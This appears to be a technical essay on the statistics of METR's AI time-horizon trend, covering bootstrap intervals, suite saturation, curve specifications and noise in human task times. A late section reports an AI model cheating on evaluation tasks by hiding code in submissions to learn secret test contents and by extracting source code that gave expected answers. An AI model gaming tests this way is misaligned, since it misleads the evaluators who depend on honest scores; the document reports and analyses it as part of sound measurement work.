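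In this series the scatter probably isn't similar across the points. Divided by √(1 − ℓ), the two GPT-4 residuals are 1.2 and −1.1 doublings, and none of the others is larger than 0.4 in absolute value. The last two rows of the table are wider because they allow for unequal scatter, but they depend almost entirely on two points. The leave-one-out standard error also tends to be too large when one point has very high leverage. An analyst could reasonably report the ±24% as a minimum, together with the leave-one-out doubling times of 113 and 153 days.

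Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval keeps the resamples but cuts off less of each tail, which corrects both for residuals that are too small and for the use of a normal cutoff. For a line fitted to seven points, the adapted cuts are at the 0.12th and 99.88th percentiles. This works with redrawn residuals and, say, 100,000 resamples. With the pairs bootstrap, the cuts would fall among resamples that contain only two or three different AI models. Hesterberg's two other remedies, drawing one observation fewer or leaving one out at random before each resample, would also make a resample more likely to lose an end of the series.

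BCa isn't suitable for seven points. It corrects for bias and skew but, as Hesterberg points out, not for small residuals or the uncertain standard error, which are the main problems at this size. Studentising the pairs bootstrap doesn't solve its problems either, because a resample with only two distinct AI models has residuals of zero. The standard error is then also zero, and dividing by it gives an infinite or undefined result.

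The studentised wild bootstrap is the best-supported resampling method for so few points. The version that Cameron and colleagues recommend tests one candidate slope at a time:

1. Choose a candidate slope, such as two doublings a year. Fit the best line with exactly that slope and record the residuals.
2. Flip the sign of each residual with probability one half and add the results back to the line.
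3. Fit an ordinary line to these new points. Subtract the candidate slope from the fitted one and divide by the standard error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then calculate the same ratio for the real data. Reject the candidate if the real ratio is outside the middle 95% of the resampled ones.
5. Test a range of candidates. Those that survive form the interval.

Seven AI models have 128 possible sign patterns, so an analyst can use all of them instead of drawing at random. Five AI models have only 32, and the pattern with no flips, which reproduces the real data, makes up 3.1% of them. That is more than the 2.5% allowed in each tail, so the result depends on how the code treats ties. Correlated releases share a sign, so twelve AI models in groups of three have only four signs to flip and 16 patterns, which is too few for a 95% interval.

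Hesterberg suggests that for the smallest samples it may be better to make additional assumptions than to bootstrap. A trendline analyst can do this for part of the problem by bootstrapping the many tasks and using the *t* formula for the scatter between AI models. METR's interval for AI models released since 2023 is about ±20% of the slope. Combining that with ±24% for seven AI models gives about ±31% if the two sources are independent. The combined figure includes some measurement error twice, but this approach avoids resamples in which half the series is missing.

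## What goes wrong when few tasks are hard enough

Bootstrapping the tasks works well only if the suite has many tasks that are hard for the AI model being measured. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. None takes longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, passes 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, so far fewer than 228 tasks are useful for measuring a model this strong.

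A suite is saturated when the best AI models pass nearly every task in it, so it no longer puts an upper bound on their estimated ability. METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the current suite "now nearly saturated".

### Which tasks determine a horizon

Setting the derivative of the fit's log-likelihood with respect to log *h* to zero gives a simple condition:

$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,(S-p)=0$$

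*S* is the share of runs that the model passed, *p* is the curve's prediction and *w* is the task's weight. Raising the horizon *h* raises every *p*, so passes push *h* up and failures push it down until the two balance. A pass on a task with a predicted pass rate of 99% pushes with a force of only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a task at 50%.

A task's contribution to the precision of the horizon estimate is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 at 50% and 0.02 at 98%, so it takes about 13 tasks at 98% to add as much precision as one at 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's results on the 82 shortest tasks add at most as much precision as six or seven tasks near its 12-hour horizon. They add less in practice, because METR also has to estimate the slope of the curve, and the short tasks mostly help with that.

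Estimating the horizon requires failures on tasks above it. If an AI model passes every task, every term in the sum is positive whatever *h* is, and the equation has no solution. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) likewise explains that METR needs easy tasks that an AI model can solve and harder ones that it can't, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest.

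Most of the long tasks still lack measured human completion times. METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 in January, but the number with measured times fell from six to five.

### The 14 tasks between one and four hours

In late 2025, before any AI model had a 12-hour horizon, one critic pointed out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which that year's frontier progress had taken place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks, yet its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes. The critic attributed this to the model failing every task of two to four hours, of which there seemed to be only six, mostly cybersecurity contests. With so few tasks, passing one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. A developer could achieve this by training on similar problems, since descriptions of the tasks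 are public.

A METR researcher replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve. The tasks are spread roughly evenly on a log scale and AI models' overall pass rate has risen at a steady pace, so many curves produce the same trend. Another reader had re-estimated each horizon using only tasks of about that length, and got somewhat wider intervals and a similar trend. Others noted that the trend covers six years and that other datasets also show exponential growth.

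These are good defences of the slope over several years. They are much weaker for comparing two AI models from 2025, or for estimating the rate of progress within that year, because the 14 tasks supply most of the evidence for both. The wider intervals in the re-estimate show that METR's precision comes partly from the assumed shape of the curve, which lets tasks of other lengths contribute to the estimate.

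### When a resample loses the failures

Suppose an AI model fails *f* of the *n* tasks in a suite and passes the rest. A resample of *n* tasks contains none of the failures with probability

$$\Big(1-\frac fn\Big)^n\approx e^{-f}$$

If a model fails only one task in the suite, the chance that a bootstrap resample contains no failures is 37%. With three failures it is 5%, and with four just under 2%, almost regardless of the size of the suite. A resample without failures gives no finite estimate of the model's ability. A 95% percentile interval cuts off only the top 2.5% of estimates, so with three failures or fewer it has no finite upper end.

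Real AI models also fail a few easy tasks, so a resample with no failures at all is rare. Resamples that lose the failures on long tasks and keep those on short ones are more common, and they cause nearly as much trouble. A suite with only two task lengths shows how. Suppose there are so many one-hour tasks that the pass rate on them is 95% in every resample. There are also four 16-hour tasks, of which the AI model always passes two and always fails two. With two lengths the logistic curve goes exactly through both pass rates, and the horizon in hours is

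$$h=16^{\,L_1/(L_1-L_2)},\qquad L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *L*₁ comes from the pass rate at one hour and *L*₂ from the pass rate at 16 hours. The real data give exactly 16 hours. Redrawing the four long tasks gives five possible results:

| 16-hour tasks passed in the resample | Share of resamples | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 6.25% | 1 hour |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 7.5 hours |
| 2 of 4 | 37.5% | 16 hours |
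| 3 of 4 | 25% | 83 hours |
| 4 of 4 | 6.25% | none |

Removing one pass roughly halves the horizon, but adding one multiplies it by five. When the success rate is 95% on one-hour tasks and still 75% on 16-hour tasks, the curve is so shallow that it reaches 50% only far beyond the longest task. In the last row, the AI model does better on long tasks than on short ones, so the fitted curve would slope upwards and never fall to 50%.

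In the first row, the fit fails differently because there are no passes at 16 hours. The best-fitting curve falls vertically just after one hour, so β grows without limit. The general form of this problem is separation, in which every pass is on a shorter task than every failure. If a resample contains only passes up to four hours and only failures from 16 hours, any horizon between four and 16 hours fits perfectly once the curve is steep enough. The estimate then depends on when the software stops searching.

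A penalty on large values of β gives a single estimate by favouring the shallowest adequate curve, which puts the horizon near eight hours, the middle of the gap on a log scale. METR's code still contains such a penalty, but METR has made it too weak to affect ordinary fits. A penalty of this kind wouldn't help in a resample without failures, because it restricts the slope but not the horizon.

Counting resamples that have no horizon as infinite keeps the percentiles correct. Code that silently discards them removes the upper tail. In the example, the interval would then run from 1 to 83 hours instead of from 1 hour to infinity.

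Adding long tasks is the only thing that shortens the tail. In each row below, the AI model still passes 95% of the one-hour tasks and half of the 16-hour ones:

| Number of 16-hour tasks | 95% interval on the horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 hour to infinity |
| 8 | 5.3 to about 3,600 hours |
| 16 | 7.5 to 83 hours |
| 64 | 11 to 29 hours |

A real suite also has tasks between one and 16 hours, which constrain the curve and make the extremes less wild.

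Failures on easy tasks also lengthen the upper tail, because they flatten the curve. If the AI model passed 99% of the one-hour tasks, the interval with 16 long tasks would be 9.4 to 38 hours.

### The upper tail in METR's intervals

METR's published intervals show the tail growing as AI models approach the top of the suite. The last two columns give the distance from the estimate to each end of the interval, as a factor:

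| AI model | Suite | Horizon | Down to the lower end | Up to the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Old | 56 minutes | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | Old | 138 minutes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Old | 173 minutes | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 289 minutes | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Current | 60 minutes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | Current | 214 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
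| Claude Opus 4.5 | Current | 320 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Current | 12 hours | 2.4 | 5.5 |

Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old suite and is 170 to 729 minutes on the current one, which is 40% narrower on a log scale. That is much closer to the narrowing of about 33% expected from the increase in long tasks, from 14 to 31, than to the 14% or so expected from the increase in total tasks, from 170 to 228. The new evaluation software doesn't explain the change, because it gave an interval of 106 to 1,258 minutes on the old tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval is almost exactly as wide as before, because its horizon is an hour and the added long tasks hardly affect it.

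The improvement lasted for one generation of AI models. Lee gives Claude Opus 4.6's interval as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from Anthropic, to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The interval is narrower than Claude Opus 4.6's, although the suite has even fewer tasks that are hard for Mythos Preview. This is possibly because Mythos Preview failed fewer easy tasks, which would make its curve steeper, as in the example with a 99% pass rate. The narrower interval is therefore not evidence that METR can measure Mythos Preview better.

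The upper ends of both intervals, 66 and 55 hours, are about twice as long as the longest task in the suite. No resample contains a 40-hour task, because a bootstrap can only repeat or omit the tasks that METR already has. Beyond 30 hours, the result depends entirely on the assumption that the logistic curve keeps falling at the same rate. METR also tried a flexible curve that follows the local pass rates. When METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, some of those flexible fits for Claude Opus 4.6 never fell to 50%.

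If one AI model had a true horizon of 100 hours and another of 1,000, both would pass nearly every task in the suite. Their results would look almost the same no matter how many runs or resamples METR used.

### How five research tasks moved a horizon by 40%

METR has published about 15% of its tasks: one of the 66 single-step questions, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five of its day-long research-engineering tasks, which come from RE-Bench. An AI model might have seen these tasks in training, so METR refitted the horizons using only the private ones.

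For most AI models the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5 to 10%, in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR looked for the cause by comparing it with Claude Opus 4.5 on the public tasks that the older AI model didn't always pass:

| Task | Collection | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model to chat | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
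| Programming contests in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's embedding | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Local research question | HCAST | 0% | 0% |

The gains on the four RE-Bench tasks add up to fewer than three additional tasks passed. Judging by their names, each task seems to be its own family, which would give it a full weight of 1.

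Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, such as a program's speed or a model's accuracy, which Claude Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR suspects that the 40% drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter. That seems the best explanation, though the checks can't rule out training on similar material.

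The private-task estimate is inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours, so METR's bootstrap did allow for a change of this size. But it treats the five RE-Bench tasks as separate families, and with about 80 families in total, only 0.6% of resamples leave out all five. If an AI model's skill at optimisation raises its results on all five, they behave more like one family. Grouping them into one would leave them all out of about 37% of resamples and widen the interval.

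### How an unstable last point affects the trend

The suite measures the newest AI model worst, and an error in that model's horizon also tilts the line most because the model is at the end of the series. The next table adds Claude Opus 4.6 to the seven AI models in the earlier example and shows two fitted lines, one for the whole series and one starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. METR calculated the seven older horizons before it corrected its fitting code in March, so the table is only a guide to sensitivity.

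| Horizon used for Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since March 2023 | Doubling time since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 138 days | 118 days |
| 5 hours, lower end of the interval | 142 days | 150 days |
| 7 hours 11 minutes, private tasks | 138 days | 128 days |
| 12 hours, METR's estimate | 133 days | 107 days |
| 66 hours, upper end of the interval | 117 days | 68 days |

The choice between METR's estimate and the private-task figure for Claude Opus 4.6 changes the doubling time fitted over three years by at most 25 days, but more than doubles the one fitted over one year. Adding the model to the one-year fit speeds up the trend with METR's estimate and slows it down with the private-task figure. Lee's conclusion that the recent acceleration might be "just a statistical artifact" is reasonable on these numbers.

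The last model's horizon has a long upper tail, so some bootstrap resamples of the trend have very steep slopes. This may be why METR's resampled slopes are skewed towards fast growth. For AI models since 2023, the slope's interval extended 30% further above the estimate than below it on the old suite. On the current suite, which measures Claude Opus 4.5 better, it extends 19% further.

### Dropping, weighting or bounding the last point

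Dropping the AI model is the simplest response, and it is harmless if the analyst sets the rule in advance, for example by ending the series on a fixed date. But dropping AI models because their horizons are too long creates a bias. Of two AI models released in the same month, the analyst would drop only the one with the longer horizon, which would make the trend look slower than it is.

Giving the last point less weight keeps some of its information. The usual weight is one over the variance. On a log scale, Claude Opus 4.6's interval is 1.8 times as wide as Claude Opus 4.5's, so its weight would be about a third as large. In the one-year series, moving its horizon from 5 to 66 hours would change the doubling time from 133 days to 85, compared with 150 to 68 at full weight. A better weight would also account for the ordinary scatter of AI models around the line, which would make the weights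 more equal. No weight captures the lopsidedness of the interval, because a variance is the same in both directions.

Treating the horizon as a lower bound fits the situation better. Statisticians call such an observation censored: the analyst knows that the value exceeds some limit *c* but not by how much. The line then maximises

$$\sum_{\text{measured}}\ln\!\left[\frac1\tau\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\log_2 h_i-a-b\,d_i}{\tau}\right)\right]+\sum_{\text{bounded}}\ln\Phi\!\left(\frac{a+b\,d_j-\log_2 c_j}{\tau}\right)$$

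Here τ is the typical scatter around the line in doublings, φ is the normal density and Φ is the normal distribution function. An AI model with a measured horizon pulls the line towards that horizon from either side. An AI model with only a lower bound on its horizon pulls the line up if the line passes below the bound, and has almost no effect if the line is well above it.

The method works well with the bootstrap. In each resample, the analyst records any horizon above 16 hours as "more than 16 hours", so a value of 3,600 hours counts the same as one of 20, and so does a resample with no horizon at all. Recording these as exactly 16 hours would make the trend appear to slow down as more AI models passed the limit, because they would all get the same value.

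The lower bound has to be trustworthy, which is a problem for Claude Mythos Preview. METR reports "at least 16 hours", but its interval goes down to 8.5 hours. The line through the seven earlier AI models reaches about nine hours in spring 2026, so a bound of 16 hours would pull it up, while a bound of 8.5 hours would barely affect it. The safer bound is 8.5 hours because, unlike 16 hours, it takes the choice of tasks into account.

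### Measuring at 80% instead

Another way to avoid the ceiling is to measure the horizon at a higher success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a May 2026 response to the Claude Mythos Preview result, Marcus argues that the suite is too easy only at 50% success and is still more than hard enough at 80%. The two-length example supports him on precision. With 16 long tasks, the interval for the 50% horizon runs from 7.5 to 83 hours, a factor of 11, and the interval for the 80% horizon runs from 2.9 to 10.4 hours, a factor of 3.6.

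However, the 80% horizon generally changed more than the 50% horizon in METR's private-tasks check, and it is more sensitive to the choice of curve. An 80% trendline is useful alongside the 50% one, but its smaller sampling error doesn't make it more trustworthy overall.

### Adding harder tasks

Only new, harder tasks can supply the missing failures, and they take a lot of work to make. METR spent several researcher-years timing people on the tasks in its existing suite, and those timings are incomplete. It also worked with Epoch AI, a research organisation, on a set of long programming tasks, but AI models had partly saturated the set before it was finished.

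METR published a further update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate public AI models on skills relevant to AI research, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers judged none useful.

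The very long tasks address the ceiling directly, but errors in their estimated lengths would shift the horizons of the very AI models they are meant to measure. Open-ended tasks would need more care. If AI models fail them at any length because they require judgement, including them would lower the estimated horizon without showing how long a task the models can handle. An analyst could fit the horizons with and without the open-ended tasks to see how much the upper limit depends on them.

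## What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap reruns the analyst's procedure on resampled data, so every refit repeats any error in the procedure. The error shifts all the estimates in the same direction, which moves the interval without widening it.

### A penalty in every refit

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code contained an error of this kind. For each AI model, the code maximised

$$C\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\big[S\log p+(1-S)\log(1-p)\big]-\beta^2$$

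with *C* set to 10. The sum is the ordinary fit, and the last term penalises steep curves. METR has since raised *C* to 100,000, which cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had also made 80% horizons too short for AI models in general.

Every resample went through the same penalised fit, so METR's intervals were centred on the wrong value. The harm depends on how wide the interval is. Suppose a horizon is 25% too long, which is the error that a 20% cut would correct, and the sampling error is a factor of two in either direction. Enlarging the suite then makes the coverage worse:

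| Number of tasks | Sampling error, as a factor | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| Current suite | 2 | 90% |
| Four times as many | 1.4 | 76% |
| Sixteen times as many | 1.2 | 29% |

Kwa and colleagues checked for this problem in 2025 by varying the regularisation parameter between 0.01 and 0.2, and reported that the trend was not sensitive to it. If that parameter is the reciprocal of *C*, as in common software, their range included METR's setting of 0.1 but not a fit with no penalty. The best AI model at the time also had a horizon of under two hours, far shorter than the longest tasks. A check like this needs repeating as AI models approach the top of the suite.

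### Other curves through the same results

The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, but AI models do fail some of them. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%. The fit avoids these large losses by making the whole curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong AI model and shortens its 80% horizon.

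Alexander Barry, who wrote the March post for METR, showed the effect by replacing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with passes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. β, calculated with METR's formula, rose from about 0.6 to 0.9.

Barry then tried eleven other specifications. Some kept the logistic curve but gave all AI models the same slope, or capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%. Others used curves with thicker tails, which are less affected by occasional failures on easy tasks, or minimised squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood. Four followed the observed success rates without assuming a formula. For recent AI models, the reasonable alternatives gave 50% horizons up to 35% shorter than METR's and 80% horizons up to 100% longer. Claude Opus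 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of specification, because its horizon is closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

To compare how well the specifications predict, Barry used leave-one-family-out validation:

1. Take one AI model and one task family, and fit the curve without that AI model's runs on that family.
2. Predict its success rate on each of the omitted tasks.
3. Score the predictions against the actual results, by squared error and by likelihood.
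4. Repeat for every family and average the scores, with METR's family weights.

The logistic curve with one shared slope did best on both scores. Barry first pulled each AI model's slope towards the average, whereas METR's old penalty had pulled the slopes towards zero. The predictions kept improving as Barry strengthened the pull, until all the slopes were equal. Estimating a separate slope for each AI model apparently adds more noise than information.

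With a shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes rather than 12 hours. The AI models also no longer have separate fits, so a new release can slightly change the horizons of older models, and the bootstrap has to refit all of them together on each resample.

Validation can only test predictions for tasks in the suite. Most of these are far shorter than 12 hours, so a specification can score best overall without giving the best estimate of the task length at which Claude Opus 4.6's success rate falls to 50%.

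### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

All the logistic fits assume that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian drop this assumption and estimate the relationship from the data. Starting from the shared-slope specification, they replace log task length with a flexible function *f*:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

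Here α is the ability of AI model *j*, and *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, which Nguyen and Fithian require never to fall. Kwa explained in his January METR post that METR kept the simple logistic curve partly because it had too few tasks to fit more parameters. Nguyen and Fithian address this problem by using one *f* for all 26 AI models. Their other specification, from item response theory, lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty by adding a random deviation for each task family and another for each task.

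The fitted *f* is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task is therefore only slightly harder for AI models than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian compared their two specifications with the shared-slope logistic fit on held-out families, using four scores and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both beat the logistic fit on all 12 combinations. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AI models the gain could be due to chance, and for the strongest models all three specifications give nearly the same curve.

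For AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, some of the new estimates are outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's bootstrap resamples the tasks but assumes a linear relationship each time, so it can't produce the flat stretch. The horizon is also harder to determine there than METR's intervals imply. If *f* rises there at a fifth of its usual rate, an error in ability that would change the horizon by half a doubling elsewhere changes it by two and a half doublings.

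### Noise in the human times

METR's fit treats each task's length as exact. Barry estimated how wrong the lengths are by comparing different people's times on the same task and by comparing researchers' estimates with later timings. About 80% of single timings are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging several timings reduces the error.

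Random errors in the task lengths flatten the success curve. A task labelled "eight hours" may take three, so an AI model that passes it appears to succeed at longer tasks than it can. The longest labels are particularly likely to be too long, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. METR capped all lengths at eight hours as a simple check, which shortened recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

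Another bias works in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues use only the times of people who succeeded, and on the longest tasks, often fewer than half did. People who would have needed longer may have given up, so the measured task lengths may be too short. Kwa and colleagues think this could lead them to underestimate the pace of progress. Barry's noise estimates can't correct this bias because they also come from successful attempts.

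To estimate the effect of random noise, Barry used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The method adds more noise, measures what happens, and extends the pattern backwards to zero noise:

1. Estimate the existing noise. On the natural-log scale, Barry gave a task with *n* successful timings a standard deviation of 0.78/√*n*, and a task with only an estimate 1.05. The very short questions got none.
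2. Choose an amount of extra noise, λ, as a multiple of the existing noise variance. Create 200 copies of the data with that much noise added to the task lengths.
3. Refit the horizon on each copy and divide it by the original horizon.
4. Repeat for other values of λ, and fit the curve exp(*k*λ) to the ratios.
5. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing all the existing noise. The adjusted horizon is the original one times exp(−*k*).

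For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. When Barry added as much noise as the data already contain, 95% of the results fell between no change and a 150% increase, so he couldn't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

The adjustment also brought the specifications closer together. The unadjusted values here follow from METR's percentages:

| Specification | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, unadjusted | Adjusted for noise |
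|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12 hours | 7 h 38 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min |
| Weibull curve | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min |

The highest estimate is 1.4 times the lowest before the adjustment and 1.15 times the lowest afterwards. This suggests that the noise caused much of the disagreement by flattening the curves that had their own slopes. Alternatively, the same rough extrapolation may have moved three of the four estimates by a similar amount.

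According to METR, noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizon of any AI model before Claude Opus 4.5. This fits the sensitivity analysis in the 2025 paper, in which multiplying every task length by a random factor barely affected the result.

### Carrying the noise into the interval

Perturbing the task lengths in each resample widens the interval to include their uncertainty, but it also shifts the interval away from the noise-free value. The recorded lengths already contain noise, and the perturbation adds the same amount again, which corresponds to λ = 1 in SIMEX. By the fitted curve, the resampled horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 would centre on about 19 hours, while the estimated noise-free value is under eight.

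A Bayesian specification avoids this by treating the true length of each task as unknown. Let *L* be the true length of a task and *t* the recorded one:

$$\log L\sim N(\mu,\omega^2),\qquad \log t\sim N(\log L,\,v),\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta(\log h-\log L)+u$$

The variance *v* is 0.78²/*n* for timed tasks and 1.05² for estimated ones. The term *u* allows a task to be easier or harder for AI models than expected from its length. The analyst gives each unknown a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data. A computer then draws many combinations of lengths, slopes and horizons in proportion to how well they fit both the data and the priors. Fitting the trendline to the horizons in each draw gives a range of doubling times that reflects the noise.

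The prior on the true lengths affects the result most where the measurements are poorest. Suppose the recorded length of a task is 16 hours, and the prior centres on one hour. The best guess for the true length, before looking at any AI model's results, is:

| How METR got the 16 hours | Prior with a typical spread of 4.5 times | Prior with a typical spread of 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's estimate | 6.4 hours | 10.6 hours |
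| One timing | 8.9 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Three timings | 12.7 hours | 14.7 hours |

METR has only estimated lengths for most of its longest tasks, so the top row often applies to the tasks that determine recent horizons. Task writers also chose the lengths deliberately, so a bell-shaped prior around one hour is questionable.

The analyst needs another prior to separate *v* from *u*. If AI models do badly on a task labelled "one hour", the task may really take humans three hours, or it may take one hour but be unusually hard for the models. The analyst can't tell which from passes and failures alone, but could with repeated human timings. METR's public data give only one combined time per task, so an outside analyst has to take the noise level from METR or assume one.

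In February 2026, an independent analyst fitted a Bayesian item-response model to METR's data, treating the human completion times as exact. The typical unexplained difference in difficulty was equivalent to multiplying a task's length by 4.7. Going by Barry's figures, errors in the task lengths could account for roughly a quarter of the unexplained variance in difficulty for tasks timed once, and almost half for tasks whose lengths were estimated.

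The distinction between a task of average difficulty for its length and a task drawn at random matters most for 80% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the analyst got 21 minutes for an average task but less than one minute for a random one, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate. METR's figure was 15 minutes. A Bayesian version by someone working with METR handled tasks with timed lengths separately from those with estimated lengths, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. A Bayesian interval can include the noise, but its position depends on modeling choices that the data do little to settle.

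### Whether cheating counts as success

AI models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. Under the standard rule, cheating counts as failure.

METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public AI model it had tested with its standard agent software. In some tasks, the AI model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these runs:

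| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The bootstrap redraws runs after reviewers have scored them, so each interval depends on one scoring rule. The interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes both other estimates. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data on several informative long tasks, so it is not a neutral compromise. It has the same effect as losing the failures in a resample, and the interval's upper end is more than a year of continuous work.

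The scoring rules also measure different things. Scoring cheating as failure measures how often GPT-5.6 Sol completes tasks without cheating. To estimate what it could do if it didn't cheat, METR would need new honest attempts at the same tasks, and some of those would probably pass. As an estimate of that ability, 11.3 hours is probably too low, unless reviewers missed many other cheating runs. METR considers none of the three numbers robust, and thinks prompts and task wording may affect how often an AI model cheats.

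The scoring method affects the horizon even without cheating. When Kwa and colleagues used graded scores instead of converting them to passes and failures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours, about twice its usual value. They thought this overstated recent horizons, because scoring 50% on a task is easier than matching human performance half the time.

### Do the alternatives stay inside METR's intervals?

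In reply to concerns about its specification, METR argues that most reasonable alternatives give horizons within its published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the analysis. The claim about intervals is correct for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimates in the noise table range from about 7 to 12 hours, within the interval of 5 to 66 hours. The exceptions are some of Nguyen and Fithian's horizons for weaker AI models and the horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol under the other treatments of its cheating.

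But an alternative estimate can fall inside the interval and still be evidence that the interval is in the wrong place. Most of the alternatives for recent AI models shorten the 50% horizon. An analyst could ignore small changes if they were equally likely to lengthen or shorten it. Because most go in the same direction, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is probably too high, and the upper part of the interval is less plausible than the lower part.

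METR's reply is about individual horizons, so the slope has to be tested separately. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope, which is probably why Kwa and colleagues found similar doubling times for the 80% and 50% horizons (204 and 207 days). Errors in the suite's longest tasks mostly affect the horizons of the newest AI models, so they change the slope.

The next table changes some of the horizons in the series from the earlier examples, which runs from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. The last three rows add GPT-5.6 Sol, using the date of METR's report.

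| Change to the horizons | Doubling time since March 2023 | Doubling time since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133 days | 107 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 cut by 35% | 137 days | 124 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 cut by 60% | 142 days | 153 days |
| Both versions of GPT-4 doubled | 157 days | 107 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol added, cheating fails | 137 days | 134 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol added, cheating left out | 120 days | 86 days |
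| GPT-5.6 Sol added, cheating passes (270 hours) | 110 days | 69 days |

The 35% cut is the largest that the alternative curves produce, and the 60% cut is the largest Barry thought noise might justify. The doubled GPT-4 horizons are only an illustration, but both versions are in the flat stretch, where the horizon is hardest to determine.

METR's published interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. All the results in the middle column are inside it, so METR's reply holds for the three-year slope if only one thing changes at a time. Doubling the GPT-4 horizons and also cutting Claude Opus 4.6's by 35% gives 163 days, just outside the interval. For a trend covering little more than a year, the specification and the scoring rule can change the doubling time by a factor of two, so anyone claiming a recent acceleration needs to show that it still appears when each of them is changed.

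Other refits support the longer trend. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, an unreviewed web page, replaces the logistic curve with one that only has to fall as tasks get longer, and gives doubling times of about 111 to 130 days for 18 frontier AI models, depending on the measure. Kwa and colleagues also tried using the fastest or slowest human time for each task, other family weights, and a suite without the day-long research tasks, and found their results largely robust.

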